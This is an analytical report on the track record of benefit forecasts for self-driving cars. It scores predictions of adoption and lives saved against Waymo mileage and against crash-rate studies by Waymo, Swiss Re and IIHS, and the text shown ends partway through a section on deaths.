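# The track record of benefit forecasts for self-driving cars, drones and AI tools

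## What a benefit forecast claims and how it can be checked

A benefit forecast predicts how much good a technology will do, in lives, emissions, time or money. It is made before the technology is in wide use. Developers, consultants, government agencies and campaigners have published such forecasts for self-driving cars, delivery drones, medical AI and office software. The forecasts matter most when a regulator is deciding whether to allow a technology at all. A new machine on a public road poses risks from the first day, but most of the predicted benefit comes only once it is widely used, so a regulator who approves it early accepts a known risk on the basis of a forecast.

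California was unusually open about making that exchange. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers in the state, let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. In the CPUC's announcement (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, but added, "I do believe in the potential of this technology". Commissioner Shiroma wanted to suspend the vote until the companies explained why their cars kept making unexpected stops, AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023) reported. That October the state's motor vehicle department withdrew Cruise's permit after a series of incidents, including one in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving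 cars* (2024) recounts that Waymo kept operating. Reynolds's statement about "this technology" had applied to both fleets, although their outcomes were very different.

The same argument is still current, and appears in the title of Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026). In Britain, O'Malley's *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (2026) promised that the cars would save lives, when Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were still testing in London.

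### The formula

Any forecast of this sort, however loosely its author words it, implies a sum:

> total benefit = (baseline harm × proportional effect per use × adoption) − rebound − new harms

Every term must be given for the same date. Baseline harm is the number of deaths, tonnes of carbon dioxide or hours of work that result from the existing way of doing things. The effect per use is the proportion of that harm the system removes each time it drives a mile, delivers a parcel or finishes a task. Adoption is the share of all driving, deliveries or work that the system does by that date.

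American road safety officials have long used a similar calculation. Aiken and Brumbaugh (2023), in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, give it as target population × effectiveness × willingness to pay. The target population is the number of deaths and injuries in crashes that a device might affect, and willingness to pay converts those prevented into dollars. Adoption is not a separate term, but it affects the timing, because the benefits arrive only as owners replace old vehicles with new ones. Aiken and Brumbaugh call effectiveness the key parameter and typically the hardest to estimate. That is plausible for a device that the law will require, since the law then largely determines adoption, but much less plausible for a product that companies must build, cities must allow and customers must choose.

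An invented example shows how much can hang on this. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year. A forecaster predicts that by 2030 driverless cars will do half of all driving, with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers:

> 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4,000 lives saved a year

In 2030 the cars turn out to be exactly as safe as promised. But the factories, permits and customers all came late, and the cars do half of one percent of the driving:

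> 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.005 = 40 lives saved a year

The forecast was too high by a factor of 100, even though the cars worked as well as predicted. If adoption had matched the forecast but the cars had cut deaths by 40 percent instead of 80, the total would have been 2,000, and the forecast would have been too high by only a factor of two. Errors in adoption can be much larger because the actual share can be anywhere from almost zero to 100 percent. However, the effect per use can be negative. If the cars crash more than human drivers do, faster adoption does more harm.

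The example also shows why national totals are a poor way to check the forecast. Forty lives out of 10,000 is 0.4 percent. US road deaths fell by an estimated 6.7 percent in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency. A 0.4 percent change would be too small to detect within a change of that size. Checking the forecast therefore requires separate data on the effect per use and on adoption. Even then, multiplying the two assumes that the cars drive average miles. If they keep to slow city streets where few people die, half a percent of the miles accounts for less than half a percent of the deaths.

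Older technology provides good evidence that the terms move independently. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane reviewed NHTSA's evaluations and found that the effectiveness of seat belts, frontal air bags and stability control had stayed quite stable over the years. Yet Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, 30,312 in 2007 and 26,098 in 2011. The number fell after 2007 even though the technology was preventing a growing share of potential deaths. Americans were driving less, and in particular doing less high-risk driving, so there was less harm to prevent.

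### Baseline, counterfactual and rebound

The baseline is what a forecaster compares the system with, and the forecaster can usually choose between baselines. An imaginary driverless car with one death per 100 million miles would cut deaths by a quarter compared with the average US rate in 2022, which was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. Compared with the 2025 rate of 1.10, the same car would cut them by 9 percent. Compared with the rate for the first half of 2026, which was 1.02 according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), it would cut them by 2 percent. The result also depends on which human drivers are in the baseline. Brookings cites an estimate by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, which would make the imaginary car twice as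 deadly as they are.

A forecast also depends on how widely a device has already spread. When NHTSA proposed to require electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, it estimated that the rule would save 1,536 to 2,211 lives a year. That estimate assumed that 71 percent of vehicles would have the device without the rule. From a baseline in which no vehicles had it, the estimate was 5,252 to 10,292. This larger range measures the full effect of the device, so a reader who attributes it to the rule will credit the rule with several times its estimated effect.

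A counterfactual is what would have happened without the system. Because nobody can observe it, an estimator has to construct it. Kahane starts with recorded deaths and removes the safety equipment, newest first. In his illustration, 381 drivers die in frontal collisions in cars with air bags, belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Without air bags, 510 would have died; without belts as well, 879; and with the rigid steering columns of 1960 as well, 1,000. Together, the three devices saved 619 lives. Removing them in a different order would change the credit each one gets but not the total. Among all car and light-truck occupants in 2012, there were 21,696 actual deaths, and the model estimates that there would have been 49,214 with 1960 vehicles and no seat belt use. Most of that gap is an estimate of things that did not happen. This is unavoidable, but it is a reason to examine how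 the estimator constructed the counterfactual.

A forecast used to make a decision should compare the technology with its alternatives. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on appraising public projects, describes appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options. Its cost-benefit test, as Prospect quotes it, compares an intervention with "continuing with business as usual". Even under business as usual, roads may get safer through other means, and a speed camera or a bus might provide part of the same benefit sooner for less money.

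Rebound is the extra use that a system's convenience or low cost brings about. The standard example is a driver who buys a more efficient car and then commutes from farther away because fuel costs less per mile. If the car halves emissions per mile and its owner travels 50 percent more, total emissions fall by a quarter. If the owner travels twice as far, they don't fall at all. New harms are those that the previous way of doing the task did not cause. Brookings quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who suggests that self-driving cars may replace human driving errors with "human coding errors".

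People's reactions can also reduce the effect per use. Motorists with anti-lock brakes, for instance, have driven closer to the car in front. Similarly, a tyre-pressure warning saves lives only if someone then inflates the tyre, so *Probabilistic Uncertainty Analysis*, a chapter of NHTSA's work on the tyre-pressure rule, adjusts the benefit for the share of drivers expected to respond.

### Who is driving

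That human element is why driver assistance and driverless cars need separate accounts. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, but only the line between levels 2 and 3 matters much here. According to SAE's public chart (2021), a person using features at level 2 or below is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". The car may centre itself in the lane and keep its distance at the same time, but the person remains responsible. From level 3 up, the car does all the driving while the feature is on. A level 3 car can prompt the person to take over. A level 4 car never does, but it works only under limited conditions. The chart's example is a local driverless taxi. A level 5 car would work everywhere, in all conditions.

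SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) excludes automatic emergency braking and stability control from its classification of driving automation because they intervene only momentarily and don't change the driver's role. In the sections that follow, "driver assistance" includes them, as it does in ordinary speech. A crash rate for driver assistance describes a person and a machine together, so it is weak evidence about a car with no driver, and vice versa.

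### Dated, conditional and "up to"

The wording of a forecast determines what evidence could count against it. A dated prediction names a quantity and a year. For example, NHTSA once projected that by 2020 stability control would be in 60 percent of the vehicles on the road and would be lowering the fatality rate by 0.08. This is a good model because it separates adoption from effect, so either prediction can be wrong on its own. A count of equipped vehicles in 2020 well away from 60 percent would count against the first. Testing the second requires an estimate of what the fatality rate would have been without stability control. The overall US rate rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but this doesn't refute the predicted effect, because the rate might have risen further without stability control.

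A conditional forecast predicts a benefit only if something else happens first. For example, NHTSA expected electronic stability control (ESC) to save 1,536 to 2,211 lives a year "once all passenger vehicles have ESC". If the condition is never met, the forecast is not false, but the public doesn't get the benefit. Anyone who uses such a forecast to justify a decision today should therefore also tell the public when they expect the condition to be met. A poor result after the condition is met counts against the forecast, and sometimes earlier evidence does too. ESC helps each car that has it, so crash records can test the claim before every car is equipped. A benefit that appears only when 90 percent of cars are self-driving, because they then coordinate with one another, can't be tested early in this way.

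Another kind of forecast, the "could save up to" statement, gives a maximum benefit that is possible but not predicted. In a report quoted by Brookings, the consultancy Sonecon claims that self-driving cars "could dramatically reduce" the 30 percent of road deaths that involve drunk drivers. The 30 percent is the baseline harm, but the quoted claim describes the effect per use only as "dramatic" and gives no adoption level or date. Almost no outcome could contradict it, except proof that the maximum can't be reached.

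Readers take such statements more literally than their writers intend. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, commissioned a test of window advertisements that promised energy savings of 47 percent or of "up to 47%". According to Consumerist's *Study* (2012), 58.3 percent of people who saw the plain version understood it as a promise of 47 percent savings, as did 45.6 percent of those who saw "up to". The FTC believes advertisers who write "up to" should be able to show that customers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances. The test is not direct evidence of how officials read a consultant's report on robotaxis. Still, the FTC's standard would be a sensible one to borrow, and few "up to" claims about autonomous systems would meet it.

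### Calibration and the four verdicts

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's definition, under which a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent probability occur. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with probabilities attached, and benefit forecasts rarely include probabilities. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always reports an event's overall frequency may be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to do in a particular case.

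Checking forecasts too early can distort the result. Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event, and scored the forecasts before all of them were due. The forecaster looked too cautious, because the data included the events that had come early but not the late ones. The effect also appeared in real data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Only 35 of 2,018 events had due dates still to come, yet including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. Lehmann's remedy is to wait for the due date, even if the answer already seems to be known. A better remedy is for forecasters to give probabilities for each year, so that checking can start early. An adoption forecast with a figure for each year could also be checked early.

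Four verdicts follow from all this, and where a forecast covers both effect per use and adoption, each gets its own.

- *Met*: the date has passed and the outcome is at or close to the predicted value, or inside the predicted range.
- *Missed*: the date has passed and the outcome is clearly elsewhere. A forecast can miss by being too low as well as too high.
- *Not yet due*: the date lies after December 2026, however hopeless or safe the target looks now.
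- *Cannot be scored*: the forecast has no date or no measurable quantity, its condition has not come about, or nobody collected the outcome data.

The following sections cover prominent cases with outcome data, not a random sample of forecasts. Bold forecasts probably get more attention than cautious ones, which would raise the share of misses. Requiring outcome data has the opposite effect, because a drone service or hospital tool that never launched has none. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar bias in forecasting questions written from later news reports, which tend to leave out companies that shut down because they drop out of the news. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out, so the share of misses among these cases cannot be used to estimate how often benefit forecasts miss in general.

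## Forecasts of lives saved by driverless cars, and how few miles they drive

In September 2012, at the signing of California's law on self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that Americans could experience such cars within five years. *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2015), by two transport researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, allowed another five years for prices to fall and concluded that the cars might be commonplace by 2022. An earlier version, published under the same title by the Eno Center for Transportation in 2013, gave 2022 or 2025 for the mass market. Both dates add five years to what companies had said about their own products. The 2022 date starts from Brin's prediction, and the 2025 date starts from Nissan and Volvo's stated intention to have commercially viable self-driving features in several models by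 2020.

### How the lives-saved table works

Fagnant and Kockelman did not attach a number of lives to 2022. They estimated the savings at three levels of adoption, with these assumptions:

| | 10% self-driving | 50% self-driving | 90% self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in crashes per self-driving car | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Extra driving per self-driving car | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Crashes avoided a year | 211,000 | 1,880,000 | 4,220,000 |
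| Lives saved a year | 1,100 | 9,600 | 21,700 |

A short formula comes close to reproducing the bottom row:

> share of deaths avoided = adoption × [1 − (1 + extra driving) × (1 − crash cut)]

At 10 percent adoption, the formula gives 0.10 × [1 − 1.20 × 0.50], or a 4 percent reduction in deaths. That is about 1,300 of the roughly 32,400 US road deaths in 2011, the paper's base year. At 90 percent adoption, the reduction is 80 percent, or about 25,900 lives. The published estimates are about a sixth lower, probably because Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that pedestrians and cyclists would get only half the safety benefit and motorcyclists a quarter of it.

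Under the formula, the rebound matters much more at the low-adoption end of the table than at the high end. When the cars are 50 percent safer, driving them 20 percent more cancels a fifth of the saving. When they are 90 percent safer, driving them 10 percent more cancels about 1 percent of it. Fagnant and Kockelman also assumed that the technology would improve as it spread, so the crash cut grows with adoption, and nine times the adoption saves about twenty times as many lives.

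In the Eno version, Fagnant and Kockelman assume that self-driving equipment adds $3,000 to the price of a car in the 90 percent column, and suggest that the extra cost might take 20 to 22 years from launch to fall that far. Counting from Brin's 2017, the column could have applied in roughly the late 2030s. It was therefore a mistake to pair its 21,700 lives saved with the year 2022, which comes from another part of the paper. They called the analysis "inherently imprecise" and offered it as an order of magnitude.

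A looser suggestion, from 2011, was that road death rates could "eventually" approach those of aviation and rail, at about 1 percent of the current level. It can't be scored because it came with no date or adoption level.

### KPMG's 2,500 lives and City AM's 25,000

The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the British car industry's trade body, commissioned a forecast from KPMG. *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) forecast a gain to the UK of £51 billion a year by 2030, along with 320,000 extra jobs, over 2,500 lives saved and more than 25,000 serious accidents prevented.

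The money is a yearly figure, but the number of lives saved is a total for the whole period. KPMG's summary chart labels the lives "2014-2030", an average of about 150 a year. Saving 2,500 lives a year would have been impossible, since fewer than 2,000 people a year were dying on UK roads. But in his foreword, SMMT's chief executive wrote only that the vehicles could save over 2,500 lives "by 2030", which a reader could take as either a yearly figure or a total.

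Safety accounts for only £2 billion of the £51 billion. The largest items are £20 billion from people making better use of their time in the car and £15 billion from more efficient journeys. The forecast also includes the benefits of cars that warn each other of hazards while a person drives, because KPMG compared a future of connected and increasingly automated vehicles with one in which connectivity stayed as it was in 2015. Even in 2030, it will be hard to tell how many of the lives saved should count toward this forecast.

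City AM's *Driverless cars could create 320,000 UK jobs and save 25,000 lives* then inflated the number, both in its headline and in its text, which said "up to 25,000 lives by 2030". The writer had probably used KPMG's number for serious accidents. Saving 25,000 lives over the period would mean preventing more than 1,500 deaths a year, most of the deaths on UK roads, starting when nobody could buy a driverless car. City AM also attributed the saving to "the elimination of human error", but KPMG had assumed that accidents due to human error would halve by 2030.

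KPMG gave adoption figures for each year, so its forecast is easier to check than most such forecasts. It predicted that 81 percent of cars built in the UK in 2025 would be at level 3, which still needs a person ready to take over, and that another 4 percent would be at level 4 or 5. For 2026 it predicted 83 and 7 percent. With the output KPMG expected, 7 percent would be roughly 150,000 cars. Companies were still testing in London in 2026, as O'Malley noted, and British factories were building nowhere near that many self-driving cars.

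Even if all new cars had been driverless, most cars on the road would have been older. KPMG noted that Britain had over 30 million cars and bought about 2.4 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take more than twelve years.

### What the 94 percent measured

Both forecasts based their estimate of how many crashes a self-driving car would avoid on the share of crashes that involve human error. Fagnant and Kockelman justified their 90 percent cut by noting that driver error was believed to be the main reason for over 90 percent of crashes. KPMG used 94 percent, which it credited to Britain's Department for Transport.

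The best-known source for the 94 percent figure is a US crash survey by NHTSA. Between 2005 and 2007, its investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that they assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, give or take 2.2 points. They assigned it to vehicles in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent, and could not determine it in the rest. According to the note, the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

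If a driver on worn tyres misjudges a gap in traffic at a junction, in heavy rain and with a hedge blocking the view, the investigator records a decision error by the driver. But new tyres, a trimmed hedge or a lower speed limit might each have prevented the crash, so the shares of crashes that different measures could prevent add up to more than 100 percent. A driverless car might also misjudge the gap. Brookings makes the related point that a driver who never drives drunk is not necessarily a safe one.

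Driverless cars might also prevent some of the crashes outside the 94 percent. A slick road was the critical reason for about half of the crashes that investigators attributed to the environment, and a car programmed to drive cautiously might have slowed down for it.

These qualifications were missing when a Senate appropriations subcommittee discussed self-driving cars on 16 November 2016. The hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution* (2016), shows three people using the figure to argue for the technology. Senator Susan Collins, the chair, said that 94 percent of crashes resulted from driver error and that "these crashes are preventable", though she added that the technology would first have to be perfected. Senator Jack Reed applied the figure to deaths, which the survey had not measured separately. Mark Rosekind, who ran NHTSA, said that the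 94 percent represented "the untold potential of automated vehicle technologies", less than two years after his agency had published the warning.

Deborah Hersman, president of the National Safety Council, described two alternatives to the same senators. She estimated that ending drunk driving would save 10,000 lives a year, and that getting everyone to wear a seat belt would save 3,000 to 5,000. These figures are also maximums, since no campaign gets everyone to comply. But they are about as large as the savings Fagnant and Kockelman expected at 50 percent adoption, and pursuing them required no new technology.

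The misreading was still around in 2024, when a Brookings article described the 94 percent as a share of traffic fatalities. A witness before Maine's legislature filed a copy of NHTSA's note to argue against vehicle inspections, saying that mechanical failure caused only 2 percent of accidents. But the investigators had mostly judged the vehicles from the outside, so they could easily have missed faults that an inspection would find.

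### The estimate of one third

In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent. Its researchers read more than 5,000 case files and sorted the drivers' mistakes into five kinds: errors in perceiving, predicting, planning, or carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation by drink, drugs, illness or sleep. They assumed that every vehicle drove itself and that this would prevent crashes caused solely by failures of perception (23 percent of the total) and crashes with an incapacitated driver (10 percent), or about a third altogether.

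The other two thirds of the crashes might still happen, in their view, if the cars took the same risks as people do. Speeding, illegal manoeuvres and other planning errors contributed to about 40 percent of all the crashes.

The one-third estimate depends on a design choice, and companies could instead build cars that don't speed. IIHS itself says that cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to avoid the remaining crashes. The estimate is also generous in one respect, because it assumes that sensors work perfectly and systems never fail. In early results, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. But this is the company's own comparison, for one fleet in a few cities, and it doesn't show what would happen if every car in the country drove itself.

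The 94 percent and one third figures both concern the effect of driverless cars per use, so someone could argue about them for years without noticing that adoption had hardly begun.

### One mile in 16,000

Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and 271.3 million by the end of June. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 alone, according to a figure Brookings cites.

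> 271.3 million − 220.6 million = 50.7 million miles in three months, or about 203 million a year
>
> 203 million ÷ 3.2 trillion = 0.006 percent

That is about one mile in 16,000. Fagnant and Kockelman's lowest adoption level, 10 percent, is nearly 1,600 times higher.

Later figures don't change this conclusion. In late October Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent Alphabet, said that Waymo had passed 300 million miles, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news brief from 观点新媒体. That total is consistent with Waymo keeping the same pace. In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million miles since they began, a distance Waymo covers in under three weeks. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether Tesla's total included miles with a human supervisor. Even if all the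 other American operators combined drove as much as Waymo, which seems unlikely, the driverless share of miles would be only about 0.013 percent.

At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about two people would die in crashes if human drivers covered Waymo's 203 million miles. Even if Waymo cut deaths by 90 percent, it would save about two lives a year. This estimate is rough because Waymo's streets are not average American roads, but a more careful one would not come close to 1,100.

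Waymo's annual mileage would have to double between ten and eleven times to reach 10 percent of American driving. If it doubled every year, that would happen in about 2037. The service is spreading, and by September 2026 it was running in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). But service can also be cut back. In November Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country, which made its robotaxis a poor substitute for a car on most long trips. The pause came after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

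Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds in data from the state's regulator that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the simulations that Fagnant and Kockelman drew on for their extra-driving assumption, shared cars travelled empty for at most about 10 to 13 percent of their mileage. If half the miles are empty, each mile with a passenger takes two miles of driving, so a car that halves crashes per mile would prevent no crashes compared with the passenger driving directly. A car that cuts crashes per mile by 90 percent would still reduce crashes by 80 percent, a case that Fagnant and Kockelman also worked through. Human taxis also run empty between fares, so empty miles reduce the benefit less when a robotaxi replaces a taxi.

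### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Adoption | Effect per use |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: Americans could experience the cars within five years | Missed | None given |
| Nissan and Volvo: self-driving features in several models by 2020 | Missed, if the cars had to drive themselves | None given |
| Fagnant and Kockelman: commonplace by 2022 | Missed | None given for that date |
| Fagnant and Kockelman: 1,100 to 21,700 lives a year | Cannot be scored: no dates for the adoption levels | Cannot be scored: adoption far below 10 percent |
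| KPMG: 85 percent of UK-built cars at level 3 or above in 2025 | Missed | None given for that date |
| KPMG: £51 billion a year, 320,000 jobs and 2,500 lives by 2030 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| IIHS, 2020: about a third of crashes prevented | Not a forecast of adoption | Cannot be scored: requires every vehicle to drive itself |

Whether Brin was right depends on what "experience" means, since a few people had ridden in test cars by 2017. But he was speaking about Americans in general, and Collins told the Senate hearing in late 2016 that fully self-driving vehicles were "still years away from being available to the general public". The carmakers' wording is also ambiguous, because a company could call lane-keeping a self-driving feature. If they meant cars that drive themselves, as Fagnant and Kockelman had to assume for their date, the forecasts were far off. Brookings cites a 2023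 forecast by S&P Global Mobility that even by 2035 consumers were unlikely to be able to buy a car that drives itself everywhere.

All of the adoption forecasts that have come due were too optimistic, but the safety assumptions may have been too cautious. Fagnant and Kockelman expected the first self-driving cars to cut crashes by half, which was too low if the larger reductions Waymo has reported hold up.

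## What robotaxi crash records show

In the United States, only Waymo publishes enough driverless mileage to test Fagnant and Kockelman's assumption of a 50 percent cut in crashes, and so far its cars have shown a larger reduction. An independent study found that they had about a third as many police-reportable crashes per mile as human drivers, and Waymo's own figures show about a fifth as many injury crashes. Both results come from surface streets in a handful of urban areas, and deaths are too rare to compare reliably.

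### Waymo's comparison

The crash counts come from federal reports. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, including every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares its reports with police records of human crashes in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, it finds 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95 percent fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

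Waymo builds its human baseline from police records and mileage for the counties it serves, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts generally have higher crash rates. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by all drivers' mileage and comparing the result with a single fleet's rate would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that police never hear about, but it makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

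Without the correction for crashes not reported to the police, the human baseline for injury crashes falls by about a third, and Waymo's estimated reduction in those crashes drops from 82 to about 74 percent. The lower figure probably understates the reduction, because Waymo's own count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

The 95 percent figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 94.8 percent, or 55 fewer serious crashes:

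> 55 ÷ 0.948 = 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers
>
> 58 − 55 = 3 serious crashes observed

With only three events, the estimate depends heavily on chance. A standard 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85 to 99 percent, even if the baseline is exactly right. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the crash "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. Three late reports of serious injuries would lower the estimated reduction to 90 percent.

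The same small count may explain why the figure has risen. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 percent for the study of 56.7 million miles. The figure was 92 percent at 170 million miles in an update by Waymo (2026) and 94 percent at 220 million in Waymo's June 2026 update. The cars may have improved, but the percentage would also rise if the expected number of serious crashes kept growing and almost no new ones occurred.

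The peer-reviewed version of this comparison, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It builds its baseline in the same way and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any crash type.

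### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a comparison that doesn't depend on police records. It counted third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold the other vehicle responsible for damage or injury. The human baseline was the rate of these claims among drivers insured in the same zip codes. An early study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

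The follow-up covered 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. These counts are 88 and 92 percent lower than those for human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims.

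Robotaxis are new cars, so some of their advantage over the average vehicle might have come from their brakes and airbags. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent, nearly the same as against the average vehicle.

### The IIHS study

In July 2026 IIHS published the most useful check on Waymo's figures, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which uses the same federal reports. Until June 2025 the federal order covered any physical contact, so the reports include cars scraping their undercarriages on the way into car parks. Human drivers rarely report such incidents. Waymo deals with this mismatch by looking only at more severe crashes and adjusting the human injury rate, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed the trivial incidents from the robotaxi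 data.

Three researchers began with 1,692 crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the 736 that remained, they read the company's narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Two of the three had to agree on each decision. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes and counted both as reportable. Waymo cars with no human driver accounted for 64 of the 159.

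| Urban area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

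The interval around the total is a reduction of 60 to 75 percent. The human total weights each city by its share of human driving, but Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, which could skew the comparison. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage instead gives a 67 percent reduction, so the choice of weights makes little difference.

The Austin result means very little because it is based on only two Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, but Waymo's true crash rate could be far below theirs or more than three times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

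The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, since 25 crashes is a reasonable sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect differences in what police record. The study's figures lend this some support. Injuries occurred in 53 percent of the recorded human-driver crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29 percent of those in Phoenix, as one would expect if more of San Francisco's minor collisions went unrecorded. Part of the difference comes from the law, because Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 of damage and California's was $1,000.

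The estimated benefit also depends on where the human crashes used for comparison happened. Teoh and colleagues used crashes from the whole San Francisco urbanised area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Their human baseline is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco, weighted towards the streets it uses, is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes can explain a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS data give 76 percent, which is still a large benefit and doesn't rely on Waymo's weighting.

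### Why 68, 82 and 95 percent can all be right

The percentages refer to different events. The expected numbers below are worked back from published rates and percentages.

| What the study counted | Source | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 68% |
| Injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 74 | 81% |
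| Injury crashes | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag crashes | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious or fatal injury crashes | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The best reason to believe the figures for injury crashes is that they are nearly the same across studies that used different baselines and different ways of handling unreported crashes.

The reduction is smaller for all police-reportable crashes probably because careful driving does little to prevent some minor collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, and the data are also consistent with no difference. Waymo's figures through June 2026 show the same pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections,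 compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear.

All of these reductions exceed the 50 percent that Fagnant and Kockelman assumed for the first cars, and the injury results exceed the 75 percent they assumed once half of all cars drove themselves. They also exceed the one third that IIHS estimated in 2020 for cars that take the same risks as people, but Waymo designs its cars to avoid one of those risks, speeding. The forecasts of effect per use were too low for Waymo's own service, but Waymo has not shown what a national fleet would achieve.

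### Deaths, and the lives saved so far

Fagnant and Kockelman forecast lives saved, and here the record is thin. Applying the national death rate to Waymo's mileage gives the number of deaths to expect if human drivers had covered the same distance:

> 271.3 million miles × 1.10 deaths per 100 million = 3.0 deaths (2025 rate)
>
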